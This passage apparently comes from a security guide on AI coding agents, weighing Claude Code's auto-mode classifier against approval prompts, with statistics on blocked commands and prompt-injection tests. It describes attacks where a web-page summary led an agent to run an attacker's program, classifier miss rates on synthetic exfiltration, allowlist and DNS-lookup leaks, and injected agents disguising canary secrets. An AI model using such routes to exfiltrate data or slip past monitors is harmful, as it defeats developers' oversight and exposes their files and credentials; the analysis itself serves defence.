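OpenAI, Meta and many of the vendors in earlier cases fall back on the user's approval. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic was arguing for its own product, since auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

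A research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a prepared environment. The testers knew it was a study but not what it measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

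People may take more care with their own files than with a test environment, so 13.6% could be too low for real work. In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that the figure isn't wildly wrong, though most of those commands are presumably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read them, even though some of those rejections surely concern quality rather than danger.

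Using both checks would have added little, because people caught only six commands that auto mode had missed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. A company that relies on approval should ask for it rarely and show the complete data and its destination. The supplier assistant's single chat post each morning meets that standard better than a prompt for every command.

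### Zero successes in 720 attempts

The tester study used dangerous commands. To test prompt injections, Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with automatic review, succeeded 5.83% of the time.

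Zero successes do not mean a success rate of zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 720 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁷²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%.

At a success rate of 0.4%, an attacker who made 250 attempts would have a 1 − 0.996²⁵⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The test attempts were also not fully independent, because each scenario was run ten times. If all ten runs of each scenario ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 independent attempts, and the upper limit on the success rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%.

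Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker could optimise against the current one. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the same warning about their own results, in which GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks.

It is also hard to tell from the evaluation how much auto mode itself contributes. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, so the classifier had almost nothing left to block. Automatic review made a clearer difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an attack success rate of 19.03% without it.

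A pilot with the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks, including data exfiltration, into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate for ordinary use. It is still more useful to a reviewer than the zero, because it shows what can happen once the model has gone wrong.

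### Fixed cuts and trained defences

Willison argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that a low failure rate isn't security. He calls 99% "a failing grade" because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He thinks the only reliable defense is to cut one leg of the trifecta, and the outbound leg is usually the easiest to cut. He praised Lockdown Mode for cutting that leg without relying on a model's judgment, but added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings aren't robust against a determined attacker.

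In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but objects that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubts that any classifier could catch a project whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a hostile package, since running packages is normal work.

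Anthropic's case rests on what developers do now. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had bypassed them at some point or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. Strict controls don't protect developers who switch them off. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

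Independent tests have been less favourable, although none repeats Trajectory Labs' evaluation. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier study of auto mode, used 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. It found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic had reported at the time, partly because auto mode didn't monitor file edits. On August 26, Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. A request to summarise a web page ended with Claude Code running an attacker's program on the developer's computer. In some runs, Claude tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the command.

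In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Three in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so this sample gives an even less precise estimate than Anthropic's, but it proves that the attack is possible. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed.

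A correction that Willison added to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) explains how both findings can be true. Claude ran code without noticing that the code would load a hostile file, but it never obeyed malicious instructions from the site. The attack was therefore not a classic prompt injection and may fall outside what Trajectory Labs tested. With either kind of attack, a data-flow diagram would show that an outsider's program could reach the developer's files and the internet. Rehberger recommends running the agent in a sandbox, restricting its outbound traffic and keeping credentials out of its reach.

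Willison's argument is stronger for any store whose loss would be serious. Even auto mode's strictest rule, never to approve sending secrets outside, depends on the classifier recognising that an action would do so. But fixed controls fail too. Copilot's allowlist included a server that forwarded requests, and Claude's sandbox performed a lookup before checking the name. Both controls worked as specified, but the specifications had missed a channel. A company should therefore block the paths it knows about with fixed controls, test those controls, and add a classifier to catch some of what the diagram missed.

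### What monitoring is for

Monitoring suits channels that are narrow or that the company can't close, and data that the company can make useless after a leak. If the resolver's log shows an access key in a lookup, the company can cancel the key, but it can't make a leaked diagnosis or a rival's price secret again. Speed also matters, because a daily check of the log would come far too late to stop a DNS leak that takes nine seconds.

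The reviewer can make an alert more reliable by leaving a made-up password in each private store. No task needs the password, so any appearance of it in outgoing traffic is worth investigating. Injected instructions may cause the agent to disguise the password, so the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that no data has leaked.

### When to redraw the diagram

A decision about a path holds only while the diagram is accurate. The reviewer should redraw it after any of these changes:

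- **A new tool, connector or agent.** It may be a source, a store and a channel at once.
- **Wider permissions or a new kind of user.** Both can add private stores without changing any tool.
- **A new default or mode.** An approval step may disappear.
- **A new model.** It may find routes that the old one didn't try, so tests that relied on the old model's refusals no longer count.
- **A change to whatever handles the output.** New log viewers, link previews and file scanners can all make requests.

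A change to a default setting is easy to miss because it takes effect without anyone at the company doing anything. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while sessions run from scripts still started in manual mode. A diagram from July that shows a developer approving each command could now be wrong for interactive sessions, even if it is still accurate for scripted ones.

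Switching modes can also reopen a route. Auto mode suspends a user's broadest permission rules, such as one that lets any Python program run without approval. The rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, so the reviewer needs to draw a diagram of the session in every mode people use.
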